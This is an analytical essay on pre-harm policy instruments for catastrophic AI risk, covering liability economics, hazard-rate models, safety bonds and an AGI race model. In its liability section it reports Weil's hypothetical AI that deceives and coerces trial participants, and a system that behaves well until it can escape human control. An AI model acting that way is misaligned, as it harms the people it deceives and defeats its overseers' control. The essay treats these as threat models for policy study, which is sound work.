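# Ex-ante instruments for catastrophic AI risk: bonds, capital requirements, licensing, evaluation, disclosure and deployment limits

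## Why liability after the event does not correct catastrophic AI risk

Ex-ante instruments are rules and payments that bind a company before it does any harm. Under liability, a court makes the company pay afterwards. In AI policy, the debate about both centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 gives one legal threshold for the catastrophic harm at issue: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage to property.

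*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that an attacker with an advanced AI system could do more damage than Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, or the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. How likely this is remains in dispute. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5%. The economic problem would be much the same if the chance were far lower.

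Catastrophic AI risk is an externality, a cost of one party's decision that falls on others. A developer that releases a model collects the revenue, but if the model helps someone build a weapon, strangers bear most of the loss. Liability is the standard legal answer because it makes the decision-maker pay for that loss.

### How liability makes a firm take care

Steven Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) sets out the basic model. A firm spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar reduces it by less. An accident causes a loss of L. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, the firm pays L whenever it causes an accident, whatever precautions it took, so its costs equal society's and it chooses that level of care. The court needs to know only the size of the harm, and does not have to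 work out which precautions were worth taking.

Negligence, the more common rule, makes the firm pay only if its care fell below a standard that the court sets. The right standard also produces the right care, since a firm that meets it owes nothing. But the court has to know what the right care is, and the rule does little to limit how much of the risky activity goes on. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil observes that after a car accident, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He expects courts to treat AI cases the same way, examining a developer's testing and safeguards but not its decision to train and deploy a poorly understood system. He would therefore have courts apply strict liability to frontier AI, as they do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

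Strict liability still assumes that victims sue and that the firm can pay. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, drops both assumptions. The firm now minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(L, y)

where y is the firm's assets and q is the chance that victims sue after a harm. (Shavell writes h for the loss.) The term min(L, y) contains the judgment-proof problem. A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it could cause, and the threat of those damages then deters it too little. Once L passes y, the firm's own stake stops growing. It will take no more care against a loss of a thousand times its assets than against a loss of twice its assets.

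### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a precaution costs $2 billion and cuts the probability of a $500 billion harm from 2% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the precaution saves society more than it costs and is worth taking.

A firm with $50 billion in assets can lose at most $50 billion, so the precaution lowers its expected loss from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. The firm declines because the precaution costs $2 billion. Since the precaution lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, the firm would accept only if it stood to lose at least $200 billion. The private share of loss (b), the fraction of L that the developer would itself pay, is 10% for this firm and would have to be at least 40% for it to take the precaution.

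Liability deters even less if victims might not sue. If they sue only half the time, the firm needs $400 billion at stake. If they sue less than 40% of the time, no amount of wealth is enough, because even a firm that could pay the full $500 billion would expect to save less than $2 billion. Delay also weakens deterrence. At a 10% annual discount rate, a ten-year delay in the judgment reduces the $0.5 billion gain to about $0.19 billion.

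Negligence works somewhat better here than strict liability. If the court treats the precaution as due care, a firm that takes it eliminates its entire 2% risk of liability instead of half of it. The required stake drops to $100 billion, so the firm with $50 billion still declines the precaution.

A charge paid in advance, equal to the expected harm, would change the firm's decision. The firm would owe $10 billion at a 2% chance of disaster, or $5 billion if it took the precaution and lowered the chance to 1%. It can afford either charge, so it would spend $2 billion on the precaution to save $5 billion. Shavell's survey makes this point about taxes on risk, noting that a firm that could never pay for a disaster may well be able to pay for a small chance of one. This is the basic case for acting before the harm. But setting the charge requires knowing both probabilities, which nobody knows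 for AI catastrophes. A court that awards damages after the event needs neither.

### Four conditions for choosing between liability and regulation

Neither liability nor safety regulation is better in every case. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) identifies four factors that affect which is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

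**Knowledge of the risk.** Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which is an advantage if the firm understands the danger better than the state does. Frontier developers probably do. Friedman points to their greater expertise and resources and to rules that go out of date while officials are still drafting them, and Weil agrees that regulators are badly placed to prescribe safety techniques. But developers may still know too little. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026), a study of cross-border AI harm, describes both the probability and the severity of the possible harms as indeterminate. In Shavell's model, developers who underestimate the danger take even less care than they would because of their limited assets alone. This condition therefore favours liability, though less clearly for rare disasters than for the everyday faults that developers see in their own products.

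Whether an AI company could pay for the harm it causes depends on the firm and the size of the loss. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers which companies could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that he thinks commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between, because they might or might not persuade investors to put in more money after such a loss. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risk, concludes that other distortions in the industry matter more than judgment-proofness.

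Trout's figures date from mid-2025, when revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic was growing very fast and investors had just valued OpenAI at $300 billion. That growth should make us less confident that a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt either company. But Trout based the $20 billion on the limits of the insurance market, not on an estimate of what a catastrophe would cost, and a loss on the scale of the pandemic would be more than fifty times that valuation of OpenAI. Much of a young AI company's value also lies in its staff, its algorithms and its investors' expectations, and little of that would be left for a court to seize after a disaster.

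A developer that causes a catastrophe may never be sued. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and Weil adds that a lesser catastrophe could still leave the courts unable to function. Even when the harm is much smaller, victims may struggle to show who caused it. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is the obvious defendant, but the legal responsibility of the model's developer is unsettled. Claimants must also prove a defect or a careless act inside a system that even its makers do not fully understand. The European Union proposed an AI Liability Directive to address these problems of proof but never adopted it.

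Some contributions to risk are too indirect to support a lawsuit. Weil's example is a developer that publishes enough about its system for rivals to catch up, which pushes the leading companies to release products hastily and carelessly. If one of those products causes harm, the victims have no claim against the developer that published the information.

**Administrative cost.** Liability costs little to administer until harm occurs, while a regulator needs a budget every year. This is an advantage for liability when harm is unlikely, as catastrophes are assumed to be. But litigation is expensive, and Shavell reports estimates of a dollar or more in administrative costs for every dollar that victims receive. A regulator would also have only a few frontier developers to supervise. In the worked example, the precaution is worth $3 billion to society after its own cost, so a regulator that secured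 only this precaution would justify any budget below that amount.

Knowledge and administrative cost favour liability, while ability to pay and the chance of suit count against it. These factors do not carry equal weight, because a firm's superior knowledge is useful only if the firm has a reason to act on it, and for the largest losses it mostly does not. In Shavell's formal model, regulation and liability together usually work better than either alone, because liability leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the minimum standard requires. But when assets or the chance of suit are low enough, no firm exceeds the standard, and liability adds nothing to regulation. Both results plausibly apply to frontier AI, where liability can still help reduce ordinary harms but does very little to prevent catastrophes.

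### Can smaller harms carry the incentive?

Weil accepts most of this diagnosis and still defends liability. In Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*|

He concedes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. He proposes that courts collect earlier, by adding punitive damages when an AI system does a modest harm that could easily have become a catastrophe. These damages, paid on top of the victims' actual losses, would reflect the larger risk that the developer ran.

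His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with severe side effects. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. Nobody at the company wanted this. The episode shows that the system deceives and coerces people to reach its goals, and a more capable system with the same flaw might have done far more damage.

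Weil's calculation resembles an older rule. Shavell explains that if an injurer who causes harm L is held liable only with probability q, damages of L/q restore the full incentive to take care. Weil in effect charges developers for near misses in place of the catastrophes that no court can reach. If N near misses occur for every catastrophe of size L, a charge of L/N on each makes the developer's expected payments equal to the expected catastrophic harm. Each charge must still be collectable, so if a firm and its insurers can pay at most M at one time, the method covers losses only up to N × M.

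The losses that liability can cover then depend on N, the number of warning shots per catastrophe. Weil contrasts an N of 1,000 with an N of 10. If M is Trout's $20 billion, liability covers losses up to $20 trillion in the first case, more than the pandemic cost the United States, and up to $200 billion in the second, less than half the harm in the worked example. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but there is reason to fear that N is low. Weil notes that a system with more awareness of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, in which case it would give no warning shots.

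Developers might also learn to prevent the small harms that warn of a disaster without making the disaster itself less likely. Weil concedes this danger in the online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and answers that damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is correlated with the large risk. This is sensible but would be hard for a court to apply, because the judge would have to estimate the probability and size of a catastrophe that did not happen. Liability would then lose its initial advantage, which is that the court needs to observe only the harm. American law would also have to change, since it greatly limits the availability of punitive damages.

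Other gaps remain even if courts do all this well. Safety research benefits every developer, so each has reason to leave it to the others. Weil would address this with prizes and subsidies. Governments that build AI systems can often claim immunity from suit. Companies may move abroad, and a firm that slows down alone may lose ground to competitors. Friedman proposes making the other developers pay what the responsible one cannot. This would increase the amount at stake, but it also requires a successful lawsuit first.

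Despite these arguments, Weil maintains that liability should come first. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the suggestion that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. But he has since added a requirement that applies before any harm occurs. Harvard College (2026) announced a February talk in which he would pair strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

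### Six instruments that act before the harm

Proposals to fill the gap include six ex-ante instruments. A safety bond is money that a developer posts in advance and forfeits if a stated condition occurs. Capital requirements make the developer hold a minimum of loss-absorbing funds in proportion to its risk. Under staged licensing, a government separately approves successive steps of training, internal use and release. Mandatory evaluation requires the developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, or to let outsiders test them. Incident disclosure requires it to report failures and near misses so that regulators and other developers can learn from them. Restricted high-consequence deployment limits who may use a model, or for what, where a failure would do the most harm.

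## The parts of the hazard that policy can change

A capital requirement and a deployment limit could both make a catastrophe less likely, but they work in such different ways that comparing them requires a common measure of risk. Economists who model rare disasters use the hazard rate (λ), the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard (H) is the sum of the hazard rate over time, so a rate of 1% a month gives an H of 0.12 after a year.

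The probability of catastrophe is a little lower than H, because the danger in December matters only if the world got through the previous eleven months. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% in each month the world reaches, the chance of getting through the year is 88.6%. If the danger is continuous rather than monthly, the chance of getting through is e^(−H), so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), or 11.3% when H is 0.12.

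The gap between H and the probability of catastrophe widens as the danger grows. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, equivalent to an H of 1.39. Halving that H lowers the probability to 50%, a cut of one third, whereas halving an H of 0.12 cuts the probability almost in half, to 5.8%. How effective an instrument looks therefore depends partly on the initial level of danger.

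### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

Gan writes the hazard rate as

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

F is the capability of the most advanced model, measured on Gan's scale from 0 (an AI that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). Ḟ is the rate at which F rises.

The term h(F) is the state hazard, the danger from a model of a given capability existing or being used. The longer people use a model, the more chances it has to act against its developer's intentions, so state hazard accrues every month even if nobody trains a stronger model. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It accrues per unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by Ḟ gives a monthly rate. A pause in development sets Ḟ to zero, which stops the step hazard but not the state hazard.

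Safety knowledge (S) consists of methods for aligning models with their developers' intentions, examining their internal workings and testing them. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), measures this knowledge by the protection it gives, so that adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the hazard at a given capability and pace. What researchers learn now also protects later models. In Gan's scenario, a developer that devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research halves the hazard about every eight months. Devoting all of it would shorten that only to 2.9 months, because Gan assumes that extra safety research has diminishing returns.

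In Gan's model, limits on computing power slow development only slightly. Research speed rises only with the square root of the computing power used, and the total supply of computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does. Halving the share that goes to capability research, from 50% to 25%, lengthens an 18-month development period only to 22.1 months.

According to the EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk*, the distinction between state and step risks appears to come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). An asteroid strike is a state risk. It is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. A step risk arises from a transition and does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

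According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought the state risks of waiting in a world without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of creating it. Gan applies the same distinction to a later stage, when dangerous models are already in use. Waiting is riskier at that stage, so Bostrom's judgment does not necessarily apply.

### Exposure and external cost

Gan's formula has no term for restrictions on who may use a model, and none for who pays if it causes a catastrophe. The next two terms are additions made here. An exposure factor (u), between 0 and 1, gives the share of the full state hazard that remains when a rule restricts access or uses:

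λ = [u · h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

With no restrictions, u is 1. The factor applies only to h(F), because restricting customers' access to the current model does not make training the next one safer.

The other addition is the external cost per month, λ · L · (1 − b), where L is the loss from a catastrophe and b is the share of that loss the developer bears. With the earlier figures of L = $500 billion and b = 10%, a hazard of 1% a month means an expected loss of $5 billion a month, of which $4.5 billion falls on other people.

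### How each instrument reaches the hazard

Staged licences and deployment limits change λ directly. A regulator that refuses permission for the next training run holds Ḟ at zero while the refusal lasts. A regulator that makes safety research a condition of the licence adds to S. Limits on who may use a model, or for what, lower u.

Capital requirements raise b, and safety bonds also increase what a developer could lose. Neither makes a model safer unless the developer responds, as the firm in the earlier example would if its b rose from 10% to 40%.

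A higher b does not always produce that response. Suppose a safeguard costs $1.5 billion a month and would halve a hazard of 1% a month. If a catastrophe would cause a $500 billion loss, the safeguard would save society an expected $2.5 billion a month. A developer with a b of 40% would save only $1 billion, so it declines the safeguard and λ stays at 1%. Raising b from 10% to 40% still lowers the external cost from $4.5 billion to $3 billion a month, because the developer would pay more of the same loss. A lower external cost is therefore not evidence of a lower chance of catastrophe, which matters much more to the people a catastrophe would kill than who pays for the loss.

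Mandatory evaluation and incident disclosure improve the estimate of λ. A regulator that put the hazard at 0.3% a month would value the safeguard at $0.75 billion, less than its $1.5 billion cost, and would not require it. An evaluation that corrected the estimate to 1% would raise that value to $2.5 billion. The hazard itself would fall only when the regulator or the developer acted on the result. Disclosure can also add to S if other developers learn from a reported failure how to prevent their own.

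### A twelve-month example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that state hazard and step hazard would each be 1% a month without any safety knowledge, and that existing knowledge halves both. The total hazard is then 1% a month. Development takes 12 months, and hazard is counted only until the developer reaches its target capability.

| Case | Months | Hazard per month | H | Probability of catastrophe |
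|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12 | 1% | 0.12 | 11.3% |
| Restricted access, u = 0.4 | 12 | 0.7% | 0.084 | 8.1% |
| One more halving from S | 12 | 0.5% | 0.06 | 5.8% |
| Same capability gain over 24 months, no new knowledge | 24 | 0.75% | 0.18 | 16.5% |
| Same capability gain over 24 months, one more halving throughout | 24 | 0.375% | 0.09 | 8.6% |

Restricting access removes 60% of the state hazard and none of the step hazard. Even a complete ban on use (u = 0) would reduce the danger only as much as one more halving from S, because half of the danger in this example comes from development.

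Two measures together lower the probability by less than the sum of their separate effects, because each has less hazard left to remove once the other is in place. Restricted access alone lowers the probability by 3.3 percentage points, and the extra halving alone lowers it by 5.5. Together they bring it down to 4.1%, compared with about 2.6% if the two reductions were simply added.

In this example, slowing down increases the risk unless it also produces knowledge. Spreading the same capability gain over 24 months halves the monthly step hazard but doubles the number of months, so total step hazard stays at 0.06, while total state hazard doubles from 0.06 to 0.12. To bring the risk back to 11.3%, the developer would need enough new knowledge to cut the combined hazard by a third throughout the 24 months.

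A full halving is more than enough if it applies from the start, but knowledge that developers gain during a delay does not reduce the risk in the months before they gain it. If the halving starts at the end of month 12, the probability is 12.6%, still higher than if the developer had not slowed down. If developers could get the same knowledge without the delay, they would do better to finish in 12 months, with a probability of 5.8% instead of 8.6%.

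### When slowing down lowers the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out this accounting for technology as a whole. They add up the hazard over levels of technology instead of over months. In Gan's notation, the result is

H = ∫ [h(F)/Ḟ + k(F)] · e^(−S) dF

A faster pace reduces h(F)/Ḟ, because the world spends fewer months at each level, and leaves k(F) unchanged. If S at each level does not depend on the pace, going faster can only reduce H or leave it the same.

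For state risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if technology eventually becomes safe, getting there sooner lowers the total risk. If it never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is eventually certain, however fast technology advances. Stopping forever at a dangerous level has the same result. They also argue that richer societies will sacrifice more consumption for safety, which is a reason to expect the hazard to rise and then fall. The gain from speed can be small, though. In their simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival by only 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%.

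The case for speed weakens if faster development makes each step more dangerous. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard from new technology rises with its pace raised to a power, ζ. Gan's formula corresponds to a ζ of 1, where pace has no effect on the total step hazard. ζ might exceed 1 if developers who hurry through several risky experiments at once supervise each one less well, and slowing down would then reduce the total. With a ζ of 2, stretching the example to 24 months would cut the total step hazard from 0.06 to 0.03. The probability would still rise to 13.9%, because the extra state hazard is larger than this reduction.

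Safety may improve with time rather than with technology, which is a more serious problem for the case for speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is a technology level, (1 + t)^k, multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)² however fast technology advances. If k is below 1, the cumulative hazard is finite and civilization may survive. Accelerating the technology so that k exceeds 1 makes the cumulative hazard infinite and survival impossible.

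Gan's scenario resembles this case because, for a given research share, safety knowledge grows at a constant monthly rate however capable the models are. Each extra month reduces all later hazard by about 8% but adds another month of state hazard. Whether the extra month is worthwhile depends on how much hazard lies ahead.

Suppose that developers in the twelve-month example learn only during a pause, and at this rate. A one-month pause at the start would add about 0.005 to H and remove about 0.010, so the probability would fall from 11.3% to 10.9%. A pause that started with less than about six months of development left would raise the probability. If one halving took more than about 17 months, no pause would lower it.

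Slower development can add risk even while researchers keep learning. Gan shows that this happens if all the danger is state hazard and it is the same at every capability level. The later months are safer than the earlier ones, but each extra month still adds danger, and there is no step hazard for the new knowledge to reduce.

These results assume that the danger ends when development does. Gan counts hazard only until F reaches 1, reasoning that an AI that capable, if people still control it, could help align its successors. The apparent harm from delay in the twelve-month example depends on the same assumption. If state hazard continued at the same rate after month 12, a developer that finished early would accumulate another 0.06 over the following year, bringing its H after two years to 0.18, the same as the slower developer's.

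If more capable models also carry a higher state hazard, the slower developer would be safer over those two years even if it learned nothing. But it would eventually reach the same dangerous models, so over the long run delay helps only if it leads to knowledge or some other protection that would not otherwise have arrived in time.

In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate if any risky technology already exists. 2PM's business commentary *Strategy* (2026) treats this as an argument against slowing down in general, which goes too far because a positive growth rate can still be lower than the present one. In a passage that 2PM quotes from the revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also acknowledge that faster growth increases the risk from new technology if the hazard rises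 more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

In the 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their argument does not count against regulating the use of risky technologies, and that their more optimistic results assume a government that weighs safety against consumption optimally. They study an acceleration of all technology together, so their result does not show whether a rule that slows frontier AI, but not safety research or the rest of the economy, would raise or lower the risk.

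### Limits of the formula

Nobody has measured h, k or S. Gan calls the productivity of safety research the central unknown and bases its value on the AI Futures Project's judgment that a system of outside risk assessments and government caps would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The estimate of a halving every eight months therefore depends on that judgment and is not independent evidence that safety research works so well. Gan also assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally to the 75%. If the true proportions differ, the same policy could have a very different effect.

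The constant hazard in the twelve-month example is another simplification. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 months of an 18-month period, so the average monthly hazard is about fifteen times higher in those months than before. An instrument that takes effect late or expires early could miss most of the danger even if it worked well for most of the period.

The terms also affect one another. Developers run customer services, capability research and safety research on the same chips, so a limit on deployment may leave them with spare computing power. If a developer used it to raise capability research from 50% to 75% of the total, the 18-month period would shrink to about 15.8 months under Gan's equations. A rule that lowered u would then have increased Ḟ and left less time for safety research. Restricting use could also reduce S more directly, since developers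 would see fewer small failures to learn from.

Finally, a single λ combines dangers that may respond to different policies. Gan's formula describes loss of control over AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026) likewise model only an AI takeover in *The Economics of p(doom)*, and note that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the total risk. Each of these dangers could have its own state hazard, step hazard and size of loss. Reducing them may also require different safety knowledge, because training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons does not necessarily make it easier to control.

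The exposure factor depends on this mix. If outside misuse accounts for 60% of the state hazard and loss of control inside the company for the other 40%, a ban on outside access that stops all the misuse gives a u of 0.4 and the 8.1% probability in the table. If the proportions are reversed, the same ban gives a u of 0.6 and a probability of 9.2%.

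## Safety bonds forfeited when a developer breaks the rules

A safety bond works like the deposit on a glass bottle, which the buyer gets back by returning the bottle. *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed similar deposits for companies whose activities might damage the environment. *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system* (Cornwell and Costanza, 1994) set out the steps. The regulator estimates the worst damage the activity could do, with advice from independent scientists, and the company posts that amount before it starts. If the company can show after an agreed period that the damage was smaller, it gets back the difference and part of the interest. Otherwise the regulator spends the money on repairs and possibly on compensation.

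Liability requires victims to prove that the company harmed them, whereas a bond requires the company to prove that it did not, which gives it a financial reason to study its own risks. This matters most for activities with no historical precedent, a description that fits frontier AI fairly well. Perrings points out in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* that nobody can calculate probabilities for such activities, and that research done in advance is the only source of information about their effects.

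### Designing a bond for an AI developer

No AI developer could post a bond large enough to cover the worst-case damage. The regulator would have to set a smaller bond that still outweighs what the developer could gain by breaking a particular rule.

Someone other than the developer should hold the money. Resources' *Show Me the Money* lists the forms of security that American environmental programs accept, including trust funds, escrow accounts, bank letters of credit and guarantees from a surety company, which pays if the firm does not. Some programs also accept proof that a firm has enough assets and a good credit rating, in which case nobody sets money aside.

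The regulator must also decide when to return the bond. If the developer gets it back when it releases a certified model, the bond ends just as the public begins to use the model and state hazard starts to build up. If the regulator waits until the model is known to be safe, it may never return the money. A workable rule might be for the regulator to return part of the bond at release and the rest once the developer has kept to its conditions for a fixed period.

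A bond makes a dangerous act more expensive for the developer but does not make the act less dangerous. If the developer would rather lose the bond than comply, the chance of catastrophe stays the same and the government keeps the money.

The event that triggers forfeiture therefore determines which part of the hazard the bond can affect. A bond forfeited for releasing a model without permission affects state hazard, but it does little about the step hazard of training the model unless unauthorized training also triggers forfeiture.

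### Harm or rule-breaking as the trigger

Suppose a developer posts a $10 billion bond, and releasing its new model without a safety certificate carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. If the developer loses the bond only when a catastrophe happens, an uncertified release costs it $0.1 billion in expectation. If it loses the bond whenever the regulator detects an uncertified release, and the regulator detects 90% of them, the expected cost is $9 billion. A developer that could earn an extra $2 billion by releasing the model before the certificate arrived would do so under the first rule but wait under the second. A bond forfeited only after a catastrophe would have to be $900 billion to deter the developer as strongly as the second rule does with $10 billion.

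The harm-triggered bond may be even weaker than this calculation suggests. The judgment-proof firm in the earlier example has $50 billion in assets and could cause $500 billion in harm. Putting $10 billion of its own money in escrow doesn't increase what it can lose in a catastrophe. It would forfeit the $10 billion and courts could take its remaining $40 billion, for the same total loss of $50 billion.

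Such a bond helps if the firm might otherwise have spent the money, or if the victims might not sue. With a 50% chance of a lawsuit, the firm's expected loss after a catastrophe rises from $25 billion to $30 billion, because the custodian pays out the bond whether or not the victims sue. But in that example, the precaution was worth taking only if the firm had at least $200 billion at stake. With a bond triggered by rule-breaking, the firm can lose the money even if no catastrophe occurs, when in 99 cases out of 100 it would otherwise have kept it.

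Harm triggers make more sense for ordinary losses. *Resourced Authority* (2026) presents a model for governing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In this model, the company that deploys an agent loses its bond if the agent does verified harm, but owes nothing more if the agent stayed within its authorized limits. That could be a reasonable bargain for a mistaken purchase or a deleted file. It would make matters worse for a catastrophe, because a $10 billion cap would reduce the potential loss of the firm with $50 billion in assets by four fifths.

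*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) describes a bond worth ten times the maximum payout on one claim, which covers ten full claims if the failures are independent. If one fault affects everything the agent is doing, the scheme needs an outside guarantor or a rule for dividing a bond that is too small to pay every claim. Copies of an AI model share the same faults, so such a bond gives the least coverage for failures that could add up to a catastrophe.

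A rule-based trigger is only as good as the rule. A developer that obtains a certificate for a dangerous model keeps its bond. How far the certificate can be trusted depends on the evaluation behind it, and the bond makes that evaluation more important because the developer now has billions of dollars at stake in the result.

### Tan's model of a race

These examples involve one developer deciding alone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) examines a race between two rivals, mainly with the United States and China in mind, to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all the intellectual work that people do.

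Deploying first costs I. The AGI is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research, and a safe AGI produces a prize of V. The follower receives a share s of the prize and the leader receives the rest. (Tan writes S for this share.) If the AGI is not safe, both rivals lose D, whichever of them deployed it. Their expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: sπV − (1 − π)D

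The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. Subtracting the second from the first leaves (1 − 2s)πV − I, so the size of the disaster has no effect on whether a rival would rather lead or follow. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose that I is $0.1 trillion, D is $1 trillion, π is 0.9 and the winner takes everything, so s is 0. Each rival would rather lead than follow if the prize exceeds about $0.11 trillion. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if the prize exceeds $0.22 trillion, and for the two rivals together only if it exceeds $0.33 trillion. Tan calls the range from $0.11 trillion to $0.22 trillion the suicide region. If the prize is worth $0.15 trillion, for example, each rival will rush to deploy an AGI even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed one. If D were $10 trillion, the region would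 stretch from $0.11 trillion to $1.22 trillion.

Tan's result depends on the strong assumption that if one rival holds back, the other deploys anyway with the same chance of disaster, so waiting gives no protection. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not strike first may avoid war altogether, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to wait. Tan also discusses a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can settle on restraint if the harm to them from misaligned AGI would exceed what they could gain by being first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's own model describes a race already under way.

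This distinction is reasonable, but it also suggests a way out of the race. If each rival believed that the other would wait as long as it did, D would matter again. Tan accepts a similar point about verification. Reliable evidence that a rival is far behind would let the leader slow down, although evidence that the rival was about to finish could set off a last-minute sprint.

The race gets worse when developers trust their own AGI more than their rivals'. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. By its own estimate, going first cuts its expected loss from disaster by $0.1 trillion, which in this example pays for the whole investment. It would rather lead than follow even if the prize were worth almost nothing. This motive grows with D, the loss if disaster happens, so the developers most worried about catastrophe could have the strongest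 reason to race.

### How large the bond must be

Tan's remedy is a cost that only the leader pays. Before deploying, the leader places an amount B either in escrow or in a catastrophe bond, an instrument covered with capital requirements and insurance. Tan's equation 10 subtracts (1 − π)B from the leader's payoff. With s at 0, the leader now prefers to deploy only if the prize exceeds

[I + (1 − π)B] / π

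Deployment breaks even for the two rivals together at a prize of [I + 2(1 − π)D] / π. The leader's threshold equals this when B = 2D, which Tan calls the double liability rule. The bond has to equal the leader's loss plus the follower's because the leader's own loss has cancelled out of its decision. In the example, B would be $2 trillion.

But equation 10 does not match the bond that Tan describes. Tan writes that a developer forfeits the money if it deploys AGI without independent safety certification, whether or not any harm follows. The term (1 − π)B is the expected cost of a different bond, one that the developer loses only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. If forfeiture is certain, the leader loses all of B and the threshold becomes (I + B) / π. The same algebra then gives

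B = 2(1 − π)D

With D at $1 trillion and π at 0.9, the correction reduces the bond from $2 trillion to $0.2 trillion, which helps Tan's case. If the regulator detects only 90% of violations, the bond rises to about $0.22 trillion. In the $10 billion example, too, a bond that the developer was likely to lose had the same effect as a much larger one that it would probably keep.

The smaller bond is harder to calculate, however, because Tan's rule requires only an estimate of D, while the corrected rule also requires π. If the true chance of a safe AGI were 50% instead of 90%, the bond should be $1 trillion, and a regulator that had asked for $0.2 trillion would have collected a fifth of what it needed. Nobody can currently measure this probability with anywhere near the precision required.

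Both formulas also leave out everyone except the two rivals. If the rest of the world would lose another $8 trillion, the expected loss would be $1 trillion, and the corrected bond would have to equal it. The benchmark is also too lenient because it compares deployment with never deploying, rather than with waiting.

Suppose the prize is $1 trillion. Deploying now is worth a combined $0.6 trillion to the rivals, while waiting until π reaches 0.95 is worth $0.75 trillion if delay has no other cost. The leader's advantage over the follower is $0.8 trillion, so it would still be $0.6 trillion ahead after forfeiting a $0.2 trillion bond, and it does not wait. Only a bond larger than $0.8 trillion would stop it.

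Nobody could post a bond worth twice the cost of global ruin, so Tan treats the result as a guide to direction and expects bonds to work best against disasters that are severe but survivable. A smaller bond would still raise the threshold for deployment somewhat. Tan also acknowledges that the trigger depends on certificates that outsiders can check and, above all, that a leading developer might consider losing its bond an acceptable price for total dominance.

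Tan also argues that a bond can deter extinction-level disasters, even though nobody could collect after one, because developers cannot tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable. This argument is unnecessary if the developer forfeits the bond for breaking a rule, because the custodian takes the money before any disaster happens and the developer knows this when deciding whether to comply.

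### Sharing the prize

Tan's second remedy reduces the reward for winning. Suppose that the leader must give the follower a share of the prize, for example under a windfall clause, a commitment to distribute extraordinary profits from AI. The advantage of leading shrinks, and if the two split the prize equally, neither has any reason to pay the cost of going first. Tan derives the smallest share that brings the race into line with the rivals' joint interest:

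s = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

In the example this is one third. The required share rises toward one half as D grows.

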